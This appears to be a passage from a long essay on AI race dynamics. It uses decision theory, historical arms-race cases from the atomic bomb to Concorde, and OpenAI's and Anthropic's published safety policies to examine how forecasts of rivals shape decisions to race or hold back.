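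On the evidence from 2025, the critics seem right that confident talk of a Chinese sprint to superintelligence went beyond what anyone had shown. They have a weaker case that the talk caused much. Rendall and colleagues say only that China may feel compelled to race if the story takes hold. Confirming this would require evidence that Chinese officials changed their plans because of what Americans said. If they were responding to American chip restrictions or new American models, speeches and forecasts would have mattered only so far as they led to those restrictions or models. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's claim that racing makes opponents more likely to race is therefore easier to defend than the claim that talking about a race does.

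### When a similar rival is deciding too

In the cases so far, a forecast or an action influenced the rival. A choice can also be evidence about a rival without influencing it. In a 1983 column for *Scientific American*, Douglas Hofstadter described a game he had played with twenty of his friends. Each made a single choice to cooperate or defect, without consulting anybody, and that choice applied against all nineteen others. Two players who both cooperated got $3 each, and two who both defected got $1 each. If they chose differently, the defector got $5 and the cooperator got nothing.

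Defecting pays more whatever the others do. But Hofstadter thought that because his friends were all clever and faced the same problem, correct reasoning would lead them all to the same answer. If they all chose alike, each would earn $57 by cooperating or $19 by defecting, so he concluded that each should cooperate. He called this reasoning superrationality. Fourteen of the twenty defected and earned $43 each, while the six who cooperated earned $15 each.

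The players don't need to be identical for the argument to work. If another player has a probability *m* of making the same choice as you, cooperating is worth 3*m* on average and defecting is worth *m* + 5(1 − *m*), so cooperating looks better when *m* is above 5/7, or about 71%. People who reason like this follow evidential decision theory, which recommends the act that would be the best news about the outcome.

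Causal decision theorists recommend the act that *causes* the best results. They reply that the other player has already decided, or will decide without seeing your choice. If he cooperates, you gain $2 by defecting, and if he defects, you gain $1. Your cooperation would be a good sign that he cooperates too, but it can't make him do so. The philosopher David Lewis, who argued in 1979 that the prisoner's dilemma has the same structure as other puzzles of this kind, called the evidential approach a policy of managing the news. Its defenders answer that people who cooperate with near-copies of themselves reliably end up richer. Philosophers still disagree. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* sets the issue aside in a footnote by ignoring functional decision theory, which says you should choose as if you were choosing for everyone who reasons exactly as you do.

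The dispute is less sharp in a stag hunt. Suppose an American official thinks China is 70% likely to race if the United States races and 40% likely if it doesn't. Neither government will see the other's choice in time to react, but the two tend to reason alike. With the payoffs of the main example, racing is worth −12.9 and restraint −8.8 under the evidential theory, so she should hold back. Under the causal theory, she should use the same probability that China races when evaluating both options. If she thinks her own government is two-thirds likely to race, that probability is 60%. Racing is then worth −12.2 and restraint −13.2, so she should race.

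But the 60% includes her guess about her own government. If she thought the United States was only 20% likely to race, her probability for China would fall to 46%, and under the causal theory she should hold back as well. The recommendation changes when the United States is about 44% likely to race. Her government's habits are evidence about a similar government, and what that government does is a proper reason for her choice, so she is not committing the fallacy of inferring "we should race" from "we will probably race". The evidence is only as good as her forecast of her own side, which becomes useless once her side decides to do something else.

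This matters more when the rivals are alike. Washington and Beijing have different institutions and fears. Two American laboratories run by former colleagues who read the same papers and worry about each other are more alike. Even so, a director could overestimate the likeness. Hofstadter chose friends for his experiment partly because he expected them to think as he did, and most of them didn't.

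### What forecasters owe their readers

A forecaster with no powerful readers can publish her best estimate without worrying about its effects, whereas one whose work reaches presidents has to consider what will happen when they believe it. She could try to keep her forecast private, but if her government acts on it by skipping tests and building data centres, the rival will see this.

*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* starts from the principle that experts shouldn't use predictions to manipulate the world. When only one forecast would come true, a forecaster can follow this principle by publishing it. When both 20% and 80% would come true, an accurate forecast isn't neutral, because publishing either number pushes the governments towards making it true. She can instead report that a race is about 80% likely if the two governments expect one and about 20% likely if they don't,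 and that they change course at around 53%. This statement stays true whichever outcome follows. Officials can also learn from it that their expectations of each other are part of the problem, which they couldn't see from a single number.

A conditional forecast can mislead officials about what their own restraint would achieve. Suppose there is a 10% chance of an AI accident so frightening that the United States and China would both hold back, and that without one both will race. A forecaster could then truthfully say that if the United States holds back, China is certain to hold back too. An American official might conclude that American restraint would stop China, but without the accident China would race anyway. Forecasters should therefore say whether they mean "if we learn that the United States has held back" or "if the United States decided to hold back, with everything else as it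 is", which is what officials choosing a policy usually need.

She should also state the assumptions her number depends on, including what she means by racing, what she thinks each government believes about the other, and whether she has already allowed for the effect of publishing the forecast. A reader who thinks the Chinese leadership is better informed than she assumed can then correct the forecast without rejecting it.

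The forecaster has good reasons not to soften a forecast that might start a race, though some people would want her to. Suppose she believes that China is 80% likely to race whatever America does, but publishes 50% in the hope of calming everyone. American officials who believe her will hold back. In the main example, at the true probability of 80%, holding back is worth −17.6 on average and racing is worth −13.6. Safety teams and military planners would also prepare for the wrong future. If readers found out, they would start adding a correction to everything she published and would give less weight to her next honest forecast of restraint. The same objections apply to exaggerating the danger of a race in the hope that people will prevent it.

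A forecaster can acknowledge the danger of her own forecast without changing it, as Kokotajlo and colleagues did when they wrote that they hoped *AI 2027* wouldn't come true. Officials can still read the scenario as a reason to hurry, but such a statement makes it harder for them to claim that the forecasters advised hurrying.

Conditional forecasts are also harder to score than ordinary ones. If the United States races, nobody finds out whether the forecast of what would follow American restraint was accurate, so a careless guess about it doesn't hurt the forecaster's record. She can partly compensate by making smaller conditional forecasts that people can check, such as how China will respond to a particular change in American export controls.

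## Past decisions made on a forecast of a rival

Governments have often built or given up a technology because of what they expected a rival to do. In some older cases, historians now know what the rival was actually doing. Whether the forecast was right is a separate question from whether the decision was justified.

A decision is justified if it was the best choice on the evidence that people had, or could easily have got, at the time, whatever the outcome. For example, a family is sensible to insure its house against fire even if the house never burns. Even when we know what a rival did, we can only estimate what it would have done if a government had chosen differently.

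### The atomic bomb

From 1939, physicists in Britain and the United States feared that Nazi Germany would build an atomic bomb first. Two chemists in Berlin had just discovered how to split uranium atoms, and Germany still had Werner Heisenberg, one of the best physicists alive. Makhijani writes that the refugee scientists with leading roles in the American project all joined above all to get the bomb before Hitler did. President Roosevelt made the project a top priority in 1941.

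Germany had a uranium project, but the army decided in early 1942 that it wouldn't produce a weapon in time to affect the war, and the physicists never got a reactor to sustain a chain reaction. Historians still disagree about, among other things, whether the physicists wanted a weapon or only a source of energy and whether Heisenberg understood how a bomb would work (Kant 2002, *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project*). Walker, in *Heisenberg, Goudsmit and the German Atomic Bomb*, argues that the project was a real weapons programme and that the team knew what it was doing.

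The Allies had mistakenly thought the Germans might be ahead, and the Germans misjudged their rival too. *Bomb Apologetics* (Bernstein and Cassidy, 1995) describes ten German physicists whom the British were holding at Farm Hall, a manor house, in August 1945. The physicists believed they were far ahead of the Allies until they heard about Hiroshima. They then made up the story that they had deliberately not built a bomb, to keep Hitler from winning.

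McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser, wrote in a 1982 essay for The New York Review of Books that Roosevelt acted on a false fear of what Hitler was trying to do. If Walker is right, that is slightly too strong, because Germany was working on a bomb, and the mistake was to fear that it was close to having one.

Roosevelt's decision to start was probably justified anyway. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a German bomb would have done 100 units of harm, that an Allied bomb would have prevented half of it, and that the project cost the equivalent of 2 units. Starting was then worthwhile if the chance of a German bomb was above 2/(0.5 × 100) = 4%. Hardly anyone who knew the physics in 1941 could have been confident that the chance was lower.

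The assumption that an Allied bomb would have prevented half the harm is easier to attack. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist working in Liverpool, had decided in 1939 that the Allies needed a bomb to deter Hitler from using his. According to Underwood (2009), in *Joseph Rotblat*, he later concluded that this argument was false, because Hitler would have used the bomb whatever the consequences. If an Allied bomb would have prevented none of the harm, no forecast about Germany could have justified building one as a deterrent. (It might still have ended the war before Germany finished its own bomb, but only if the Allies had used it.)

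The forecast also stopped being true before the project ended. The Federation of American Scientists (1994) says that British scientists learned as early as the summer of 1943 that Germany wasn't going to get a bomb, but made no great effort to tell the Americans, who didn't accept what they were told. In November 1944, American investigators found papers in Strasbourg that supported the same conclusion. By then the Allies had spent much of the money, so even a small risk of a German bomb might have justified finishing the project, but that risk was close to zero.

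Rotblat was unhappy after moving to Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory where scientists designed the bomb, but he kept working in case the Germans found a shortcut. In *Leaving the bomb project* (1985), he recalls a dinner in March 1944 at which General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, said that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. When Rotblat learned late that year that the Germans had given up on building a bomb, he asked to leave, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. *Joseph Rotblat's Interview*, from the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, calls him the only scientist to leave the project for moral reasons.

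Many of Rotblat's colleagues had also joined because of Germany. He says the most common reason they stayed was curiosity about whether the calculations were right. Others thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan quickly, and some agreed that the work should stop but feared for their careers. He says most scientists were content to let somebody else decide how to use their work.

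The argument about Japan was serious, but it was unrelated to beating Germany to the bomb and needed its own defence. Few people at Los Alamos seem to have asked for one. The intelligence chief can't have helped by forbidding Rotblat to discuss why he was leaving, so Rotblat had to say he was worried about his wife in Poland. Forty years later, Rotblat wasn't sure he would behave differently in a similar war.

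### The hydrogen bomb

In a September 1945 memo to President Truman, Secretary of War Henry Stimson forecast that the Soviets would almost certainly start a secret and desperate arms race if the United States kept the bomb to itself and negotiated with the weapon "rather ostentatiously on our hip". Gordon Arneson, who worked for Stimson, reads from the memo in an interview for WGBH's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age*. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy, but the Soviets refused the inspections. They tested their first atomic bomb in August 1949. They had begun work on it during the war, so a friendlier approach in 1945 might have changed very little.

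Groves had expected the Soviets to need twenty years or more to build an atomic bomb. The physicist Herbert York, who later ran one of the two American weapons laboratories, notes in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975) that most atomic scientists had said four or five years. The first Soviet test came four years and six weeks after the first American one. Even so, nearly everybody in Washington was shocked, and several physicists and politicians began to demand a much bigger weapon in response.

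An atomic bomb splits heavy atoms. A hydrogen bomb, then called the Super, uses an atomic bomb to make light atoms fuse, and adding fuel can make the explosion larger more or less indefinitely. The Atomic Energy Commission asked its scientific advisers whether to start an all-out effort to build one. The General Advisory Committee (1949), under J. Robert Oppenheimer, replied on 30 October. All eight members present opposed this, although they thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of success within five years.

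They supported other work on nuclear weapons. In the same report they recommended studying how to produce more fissionable material and working harder to develop atomic weapons for the battlefield. They objected to building a bomb hundreds of times as powerful as existing ones, because no one could use it without killing enormous numbers of civilians. Six of the eight wrote that the danger to mankind outweighed any military advantage and that nobody should ever produce such a weapon.

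These six had two separate answers to the objection that the Soviets might build one:

1. By holding back, the United States could set an example and so put some limits on war.
2. If the Soviets went ahead regardless, an American programme wouldn't deter them from doing so. If they then used the bomb, the United States could retaliate about as effectively with its large stock of atomic bombs.

The first answer, that American restraint could set an example, assumes that Soviet conduct depended on American conduct. The second accepts the forecast that the Soviet Union would race but denies that the United States would need the same weapon. A critic could therefore refute the first answer, and the second would still be an argument against building the bomb.

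Acheson mostly attacked the hope that the Soviets would follow American restraint. Arneson remembers him coming back baffled from a talk with Oppenheimer and asking, "How can you expect a paranoid adversary to disarm by example?" Bundy found that neither Oppenheimer nor his colleague James Conant ever gave solid reasons to expect the Soviets to follow. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb and later became a dissident, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin's government would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness and continued its own work.

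The other two members, Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi, instead wanted Truman to renounce the weapon on ethical grounds and invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop it. They thought American instruments would probably detect a test by any country that broke the pledge, even without inspectors on the ground, and that the atomic stockpile would protect the United States in the meantime.

Truman appears to have decided to develop the hydrogen bomb before he heard a detailed case for it. By 19 January 1950 he had told Acheson that he agreed with the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed forces. They had written that the Soviets would develop the weapon even if the United States didn't, and that it would be "intolerable" if only the Soviets had it. On 31 January three advisers brought him their recommendation in a meeting that lasted seven minutes. "Can the Russians do it?" he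 asked, and they all nodded. "In that case," he said, "we have no choice. We'll go ahead." This exchange comes from Arneson, who wasn't in the room and, according to Bundy, probably heard about it from Acheson.

According to Arneson, Truman asked what the Soviets could do, not whether they would do it or whether they would still do it if both countries had to stop. He could have taken a forecast from the Joint Chiefs, but theirs covered only what would happen if the United States alone held back. The claim that a Soviet lead would be intolerable was a value judgment, and this was the claim Oppenheimer's committee had disputed.

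The prediction that the Soviets could build a hydrogen bomb was correct. The United States exploded its first true hydrogen bomb, a device called Mike, in November 1952. It released as much energy as 10 million tons of TNT, about a thousand times as much as the first atomic bombs. The Soviets tested a bomb that used some fusion in August 1953, but York says it was probably smaller than the largest American atomic bomb. By his definition, they tested their first true hydrogen bomb in November 1955.

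York then estimated what would have happened if Truman had taken the committee's advice and the Soviets had ignored his example. He assumed the United States would have kept improving its atomic bombs and started a crash programme after the Soviet test of August 1953.

| | First American hydrogen bomb | First Soviet hydrogen bomb |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | November 1952 | November 1955 |
| York's most probable outcome of restraint | September 1955 to April 1956 | 1957 or 1958 |
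| York's worst plausible outcome | September 1955 to April 1956 | November 1955 |

At worst, the United States would have been about five months behind. York thought this would hardly have mattered, because it takes years to get from a prototype to a large stock of weapons, and the United States had more factories and already had a very powerful atomic bomb. He expected the Soviets to have been slower without the Mike test, partly because its fallout may have shown them how to build a better bomb. That part of his argument looks weaker now, because Sakharov recalled that Soviet scientists collected snow to analyse after the test, but a chemist absent-mindedly poured the sample down the drain. But York's worst case doesn't depend on a Soviet delay, so his main conclusion still holds.

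York also had the advantage of knowing both countries' test dates. In 1950 nobody could have known that the Soviets would need almost six years. But the committee had already pointed out that a test would be detectable and that the United States could retaliate without the new weapon, both of which made restraint fairly safe.

Bundy accepts York's technical argument but thinks Truman made the right choice between the two options his advisers gave him. If a president had held back alone and the Soviets had then announced a breakthrough, the political damage at home would have been enormous. But Bundy objects that there was a third option, which was to propose that neither country test a hydrogen bomb. Nobody could be sure of having such a weapon without testing it, and each side could detect the other's tests from outside its borders. Research could have continued on paper under such a ban.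 The proposal would have been a version of Fermi and Rabi's pledge, and as far as Bundy could discover, no one ever asked them to say more about the pledge.

Bundy doesn't claim that Stalin would have agreed, and Sakharov's account suggests that he wouldn't have. But an offer would have delayed the United States little, since it could have prepared to build while it waited for an answer. The forecast was right, and going ahead may even have been the best choice if the Soviets refused. But Truman was not justified in saying that he had no choice, since he had not yet asked the Soviets to agree.

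### The missile gap

A few years later the Americans forecast a race in a different weapon and greatly overestimated their rival. In August 1957 the Soviet Union successfully tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which can carry a nuclear warhead between continents, and that October it used the same kind of rocket to launch Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. In December American intelligence judged that the Soviet ICBM programme had an extremely high priority and might be on a "crash" basis, according to a historical essay from the CIA (1975).

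The Office of the Historian's *National Intelligence Estimate* gives the official forecast as 140 to 200 Soviet ICBMs on launchers by mid-1961. Journalists forecast more. According to the encyclopedia article *Missile gap*, the columnist Joseph Alsop told his readers in 1959 that the Soviets could have as many as 1,500 missiles by 1963, against 130 American ones. Senator John F. Kennedy began to warn voters about the "missile gap" in 1958 and made it an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign.

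The Soviets had deployed four ICBMs, so the official forecast was about 35 to 50 times too high. Their first ICBM, the R-7, was completely impractical as a weapon, and they were still developing a better one, according to the military history site Weapons and Warfare. In September 1961 American intelligence cut its figure to between 10 and 25, which was still too high.

Analysts knew that the Soviets could build long-range missiles and assumed they would quickly build many. They had little else to go on, because the Soviet Union was closed to foreigners and American spy planes had photographed only parts of it. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, also boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The CIA describes the dispute as an "information gap". Better intelligence, including photographs from the first spy satellites, closed that gap in late 1961.

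In *What was the Missile Gap?*, the CIA calls the estimates "reasonable, although erroneous". This calls for some caution because the agency is judging its own profession, but the description seems fair for the official figures. It is much too favorable for Alsop's. An internal CIA paper from 1968 adds that the estimates contributed to the scare but did not cause it, because Soviet successes in space had already impressed analysts, politicians and the public.

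President Eisenhower had the same official forecast and resisted demands for a far larger missile programme. The United States had a big lead in bombers, and its first submarines with nuclear missiles were almost ready. Kennedy took office in January 1961 and soon asked Congress to speed up submarine missiles and Minuteman, a new ICBM. Missiles take years to build, so it was reasonable to order some while the facts were uncertain. But in September the administration learned that the United States was far ahead in missiles, and it still went on to deploy a thousand Minutemen.

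Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, said in a 1967 speech that the United States had built more than it would have needed if it had known what the Soviets planned. He denied that the 1961 decision was unjustified, because he had had to allow for what they might do. That is a good defence of the first orders, but it does little to justify keeping to the full number after the evidence changed. The historian Desmond Ball, in *Politics and Force Levels* (1980), attributes much of the decision to domestic politics, since the Air Force and its supporters in Congress wanted even more missiles.

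By 1964, American intelligence estimated 205 to 235 Soviet launchers, so a force of the size forecast for 1961 arrived about three years late. RealClearHistory's *Blame Bad Numbers for ICBM Scare* (2021) argues that the missile gap helped set patterns that lasted throughout the Cold War. The forecast may have been partly self-fulfilling, although the Soviets had other reasons to build, including their humiliation in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962.

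### Biological weapons

The United States gave up its biological weapons in 1969, and the Soviet Union secretly built more. On 25 November, President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would destroy its stockpile and limit its research to defence, such as vaccines. The following February, he also renounced toxins, the poisons that living things produce. In 1972 both countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans these weapons but has no system of inspections.

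Nixon's decision to give up biological weapons didn't depend on a forecast that the Soviets would stop making them. Jonathan Tucker's history of the decision, "A Farewell to Germs" (2002), describes a long government review in which officials had very little solid intelligence about the Soviet programme. The Joint Chiefs wanted to keep the ability to make the weapons. The case against them was mostly that they acted slowly, depended on the weather and could infect one's own side, so generals had little use for them. They were also much cheaper than nuclear weapons, so a superpower with a large nuclear arsenal had strong reason to discourage poorer countries from wanting them. The United States could also answer a biological attack with nuclear weapons.

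The Soviets did not follow, though American officials may have hoped they would. Within about two years of signing the convention, the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that developed biological weapons in secret. The whole programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people, who worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned how big the programme was only after one of its senior scientists defected in 1989. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

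Soviet racing would have made American restraint a mistake if an American biological arsenal could have deterred the Soviets or protected Americans from them. It's hard to see how it could have done either. Nuclear weapons already threatened the Soviets with something worse, and spreading one disease doesn't stop an outbreak of another. Defence does help against a biological attack, and Nixon had kept the right to work on it. Restraint was the better choice whether or not the Soviets raced, so the second answer that Oppenheimer's committee gave about the hydrogen bomb applies even more clearly here.

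The convention is easier to criticise than Nixon's decision because it had no inspections, and Western governments that trusted it may have put too little effort into intelligence and vaccines. That could have led to many deaths in a war. But the mistake would have been to rely on a forecast of Soviet *restraint*, and an American government could have avoided it without making any weapons.

The Soviets seem to have made a bad forecast too. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, wrote that he and his colleagues believed the Americans were still secretly making biological weapons. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, has suggested that American intelligence encouraged this belief. At about the time of Nixon's announcement, the Americans were using double agents to feed the Soviets false information about secret American weapons research, apparently hoping they would waste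 money trying to keep up. If Garthoff is right, the United States gave its rival a reason to race while it was giving up biological weapons. It isn't clear how much the deception mattered, since Soviet scientists also wanted money and were excited about genetic engineering.

### Supersonic airliners

The race to build a supersonic airliner was for money and prestige. In November 1962 Britain and France agreed to build Concorde, which would fly at twice the speed of sound, and the Soviet Union was soon working on a similar aircraft, the Tu-144. In June 1963 Pan American, a major American airline, took options to buy Concordes. The next day President Kennedy announced that the United States would help pay for a supersonic airliner of its own.

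Supporters of the American supersonic airliner project forecast that the Europeans and the Soviets would go ahead with theirs, and that the winner would dominate a huge market. American officials expected airlines to buy about 500 supersonic aircraft by 1990. They argued that if the United States stayed out, it would lose its lead in aviation and tens of thousands of jobs.

In March 1971 both houses of Congress voted to stop funding Boeing's supersonic airliner, the Senate by 51 votes to 46. The government had by then spent roughly a billion dollars, and the company hadn't finished a prototype. Opponents objected to the cost, possible damage to the upper atmosphere, and above all the sonic boom, the loud bang people on the ground hear when an aircraft passes faster than sound. Mel Horwitch describes the campaign in *Clipped Wings* (1982).

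The first forecast was right. Concorde and the Tu-144 had both flown before the vote, and both went into service. But their commercial results would have disappointed anyone who supported the American project for commercial reasons. Only fourteen Concordes carried paying passengers, all for the national airlines of Britain and France, and the Tu-144 made 55 passenger flights before Aeroflot withdrew it in 1978. Boeing meanwhile sold large numbers of the 747, which was slower and much cheaper to run.

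Some of this was luck, because Congress could not have known that oil prices would soon roughly quadruple. But opponents had good evidence about the noise. In 1964 the government had flown supersonic jets over Oklahoma City several times a day for six months, and about a quarter of the residents told interviewers they couldn't learn to live with the noise. An airliner that couldn't fly at full speed over land would have far fewer routes, so an official in 1971 had reason to doubt the figure of 500.

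The American government also reduced the prize by banning supersonic civilian flights over land in 1973, which made Concorde useless for routes such as New York to Los Angeles. A country with a big enough market can make a race less attractive to its rivals by restricting what they can sell there.

### How much the five cases can show

The table gives a rough verdict on each case, along with one important way in which it differs from an AI race.

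| Case | Was the forecast right? | Was the decision justified? | Difference from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | Partly: Germany had a project but was far behind | Starting, probably; continuing because of Germany, no | Wartime, with one customer |
| Hydrogen bomb | Yes | Disputed; Truman never explored a test ban | Other countries could detect tests |
| Missile gap | No: official figures were 35 to 50 times too high | As a short-term precaution, perhaps; at full size, no | Satellites could count launchers |
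| Biological weapons | Officials knew little, and any hope of Soviet restraint was wrong | Yes | Little military or commercial value |
| Supersonic airliners | Right about the rivals, wrong about the market | Yes | Losing was cheap |

Five cases are far too few to estimate how often racing is a mistake. They are also famous, and people choose examples knowing how they ended. A list that included British rearmament in the 1930s would favor restraint less, because Germany really was preparing for war and Britain had good reason to wish it had rearmed sooner.

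Fermi and Rabi could suggest a pledge without inspectors because a large nuclear explosion leaves traces that other countries can detect. AI is harder to monitor because the same chips can be used for harmless or dangerous projects. Biology poses a similar problem, since a vaccine factory can look much like a weapons factory, and the Soviets hid their biological weapons programme for well over a decade.

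Restraint would also cost AI developers more money. Nobody was making money from hydrogen bombs or anthrax, so a president who gave them up would disappoint generals and scientists, but not customers. The supersonic airliner was a commercial project, but Congress was able to drop it partly because its profits looked doubtful. Companies already earn a great deal from AI, and many people who might accept a slower arms race would be unhappy to give up the medicines or software they expect from it.

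Loss of control over AI is the danger with the least precedent in these five cases. A hydrogen bomb's owner could decide whether to use it, and the bomb could not make plans of its own. The closest event to a loss of control was the leak at Sverdlovsk, which killed citizens of the country that was racing. This danger makes winning an AI race worth less, but it also makes a reckless rival more frightening. American atomic bombs could deter the Soviets from using a hydrogen bomb, but such threats do nothing to prevent an accident in a rival's laboratory.

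## How AI companies and governments use forecasts of their rivals

Some AI companies have published rules for what they will do if a rival gets ahead or drops its safeguards, whereas Truman had no rule written in advance for what to do if the Soviets could build a hydrogen bomb. Governments have also published their reasons for competing. In these documents, a forecast of the rival can be a reason to enter the field, a condition for relaxing safeguards, a reason not to hold back alone, or a reason to seek an agreement.

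A company that responds to what it expects a rival to do, rather than to what the rival has done, may start a race by mistake. Governments have made this kind of error. In the late 1950s, American forecasts of a "missile gap" greatly overestimated how many long-range missiles the Soviet Union would soon have. A company that waits for proof is less likely to make this mistake, but it may respond too late. Who judges the rival also matters, because a company that wants to go faster has a reason to believe the worst of its competitors.

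### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI worried that late-stage AGI development could become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". OpenAI said a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

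A forecast that a careful rival will probably win can be a reason to stop racing, because competing with it would mostly make it hurry. This reverses the usual argument, which treats a rival's likely success as a reason to race. The decision to stop and help the rival has to be based on a forecast, since nobody can help it build AGI carefully once it has already done so.

OpenAI would have made nearly all the judgements itself, including whether the rival was careful enough and whether it was really ahead. A company two months behind can easily persuade itself that it will catch up. The trigger also applied to one project at a time. Suppose three careful rivals each had an independent 30% chance of succeeding within two years. The chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%, but no single rival passes 50%, so OpenAI could go on competing with all three.

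In the same Charter, OpenAI justifies building AI by arguing that it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to influence what AGI does to the world, because policy and safety advocacy alone wouldn't be enough. A company that believes this will find it hard to give up its place at the front, even to a rival it admires.

OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) still cited the promise as one of the ways the company had tried to align its incentives with a good outcome. Euronews (2026) reports that the principles OpenAI published in April 2026 no longer include it. Earlier that month, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had written that AGI has a "ring of power" to it that "makes people do crazy things". He proposed sharing the technology broadly so that nobody has the ring.

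Sharing AI widely might make losing a race less frightening, because the winner couldn't keep the benefits to itself, but it wouldn't make an uncontrollable system safer. OpenAI isn't known to have applied its promise to anyone in the eight years it was in effect, so its rivals never learned whether the company would have kept it.

### Relaxing safeguards because a rival has none

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) sets the company's rules for models that could cause severe harm, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon. A model with "High" capability needs adequate safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development.

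If another developer builds or releases such a system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI's framework allows the company to lower its own requirements for that kind of danger, but only if it can "rigorously confirm that such a scenario has occurred". It must also judge that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm", announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

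The clause therefore responds to observed conduct, and a forecast that a rival is about to drop its safeguards would not be enough to trigger it. OpenAI left most of these conditions out of the sentence in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that drew the most attention. That sentence begins with a rival's release of a high-risk system and ends "we may adjust our requirements". Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the new framework had picked out this line.

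The full clause answers some of that criticism, but the test of "overall risk" is weaker than it looks. Suppose a careless rival's model creates a 5% chance of a disaster each year, and OpenAI decides that the half a percentage point it would add by relaxing its own safeguards isn't meaningful. If ten developers reach the same conclusion, they together add five points and double the risk, like Glover's bandits, who each took only one bean from each plate. The requirement to keep safeguards stronger than the rival's doesn't prevent this, because all ten can keep theirs slightly stronger than those of the most careless developer.

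OpenAI also considers rivals' conduct in its ordinary decisions. When its internal Safety Advisory Group decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other things, "the baseline risk from other deployments". The group then makes a recommendation and OpenAI's leadership takes the final decision, without any outsider having to confirm what the rival did. OpenAI says it will publish its reasons for releasing major models, which should reveal when rivals' deployments were decisive, but it may summarise or redact them.

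The clause may not last, because OpenAI was rewriting the whole framework in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, which classified the company's Astra model as Critical for cybersecurity on 1 September, still linked to the 2025 version.

### Why Anthropic won't promise to pause alone

Anthropic's stated reason for building AI is a version of the replacement argument. In its January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, the company calls its position a "calculated bet". If powerful AI is "coming regardless", it would rather have developers focused on safety at the frontier than leave the frontier to others. Amodei (2026) adds a geopolitical reason in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argues that refusing to build AI would deny people its benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian governments, though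 he also thinks it reckless to go too fast. In both passages, people who want to build AI use a forecast of what others will do as a reason to build it.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy contains its rules for managing catastrophic risks. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund of the research organisation GovAI, the old policy set out which safeguards each level of capability would require and committed Anthropic to pausing development if it didn't have them. Anthropic says it made this commitment "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same".

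Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in February, separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever happens from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide measures "unilaterally". If one developer paused while the others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic writes that this situation "has not yet arisen" but "looks likely enough that we want to prepare for it".

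Anthropic changed its policy because of predicted conduct, whereas OpenAI's clause requires that the conduct "has occurred". The comparison is slightly unfair to Anthropic, because OpenAI's clause is about weakening safeguards, while Anthropic withdrew a promise. A company can still pause without having promised to, as Anthropic (2026) clarified in April. In version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from July, Anthropic says it "would strongly consider pausing" even in cases its commitments don't cover.

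People disagreed about how much had changed. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by someone at Anthropic who had pushed for the new version, points out that the company could always revise the policy and had said it might do so if other developers didn't make similar commitments. It also admits that readers could easily think Anthropic was making a commitment it couldn't back out of, and that this was Anthropic's fault. A commenter on the LessWrong copy replies that if the commitment had depended on other companies all along, Anthropic could have said so in the policy.

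The commenter is right about the effect on other developers. A director at another laboratory would think Anthropic more likely to hold back after reading the old policy than after reading the new one. In a stag hunt, that difference could be enough to change her best choice. But if Anthropic was never going to keep the promise under pressure, her forecast based on the old policy was false.

Anthropic still has some commitments that depend on its competitors. They apply to "highly capable" models, which could roughly double the speed of AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model and "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model", it will delay development until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has "strong evidence" that all competitors with such models can make such an argument, it will match their safety, delaying development if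 necessary.

These conditions are hard to meet. Suppose Anthropic thinks there is a 30% chance that a competitor will soon have a highly capable model. A 70% chance that none will is not clear evidence, so the first commitment doesn't apply. Or suppose there are five such competitors, each with an 80% chance of being able to make the safety argument. If those chances are independent, the chance that all five can make it is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. With enough competitors, a forecast that at least one will be careless is nearly always right, and one careless competitor is enough to release Anthropic from its promise to match the rest.

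Anthropic also applies different standards of proof to starting and ending a delay. It must delay only if it has clear evidence of its lead, but the delay lasts only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". It acknowledges that it will often lack the information to know whether the conditions hold.

Anthropic has stricter procedures than OpenAI for decisions that rest on what rivals are doing. If it judges that industry-wide risk is high and goes ahead partly because its own share of that risk is small, it has to report publicly how its models compare with its competitors', what good it expects to do by continuing, and what it has done to get the risk regulated. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy normally approve these reports. When the comparison with rivals plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body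 that chooses some of the directors, must also approve them. Outside reviewers may publish criticisms of some reports but cannot veto them.

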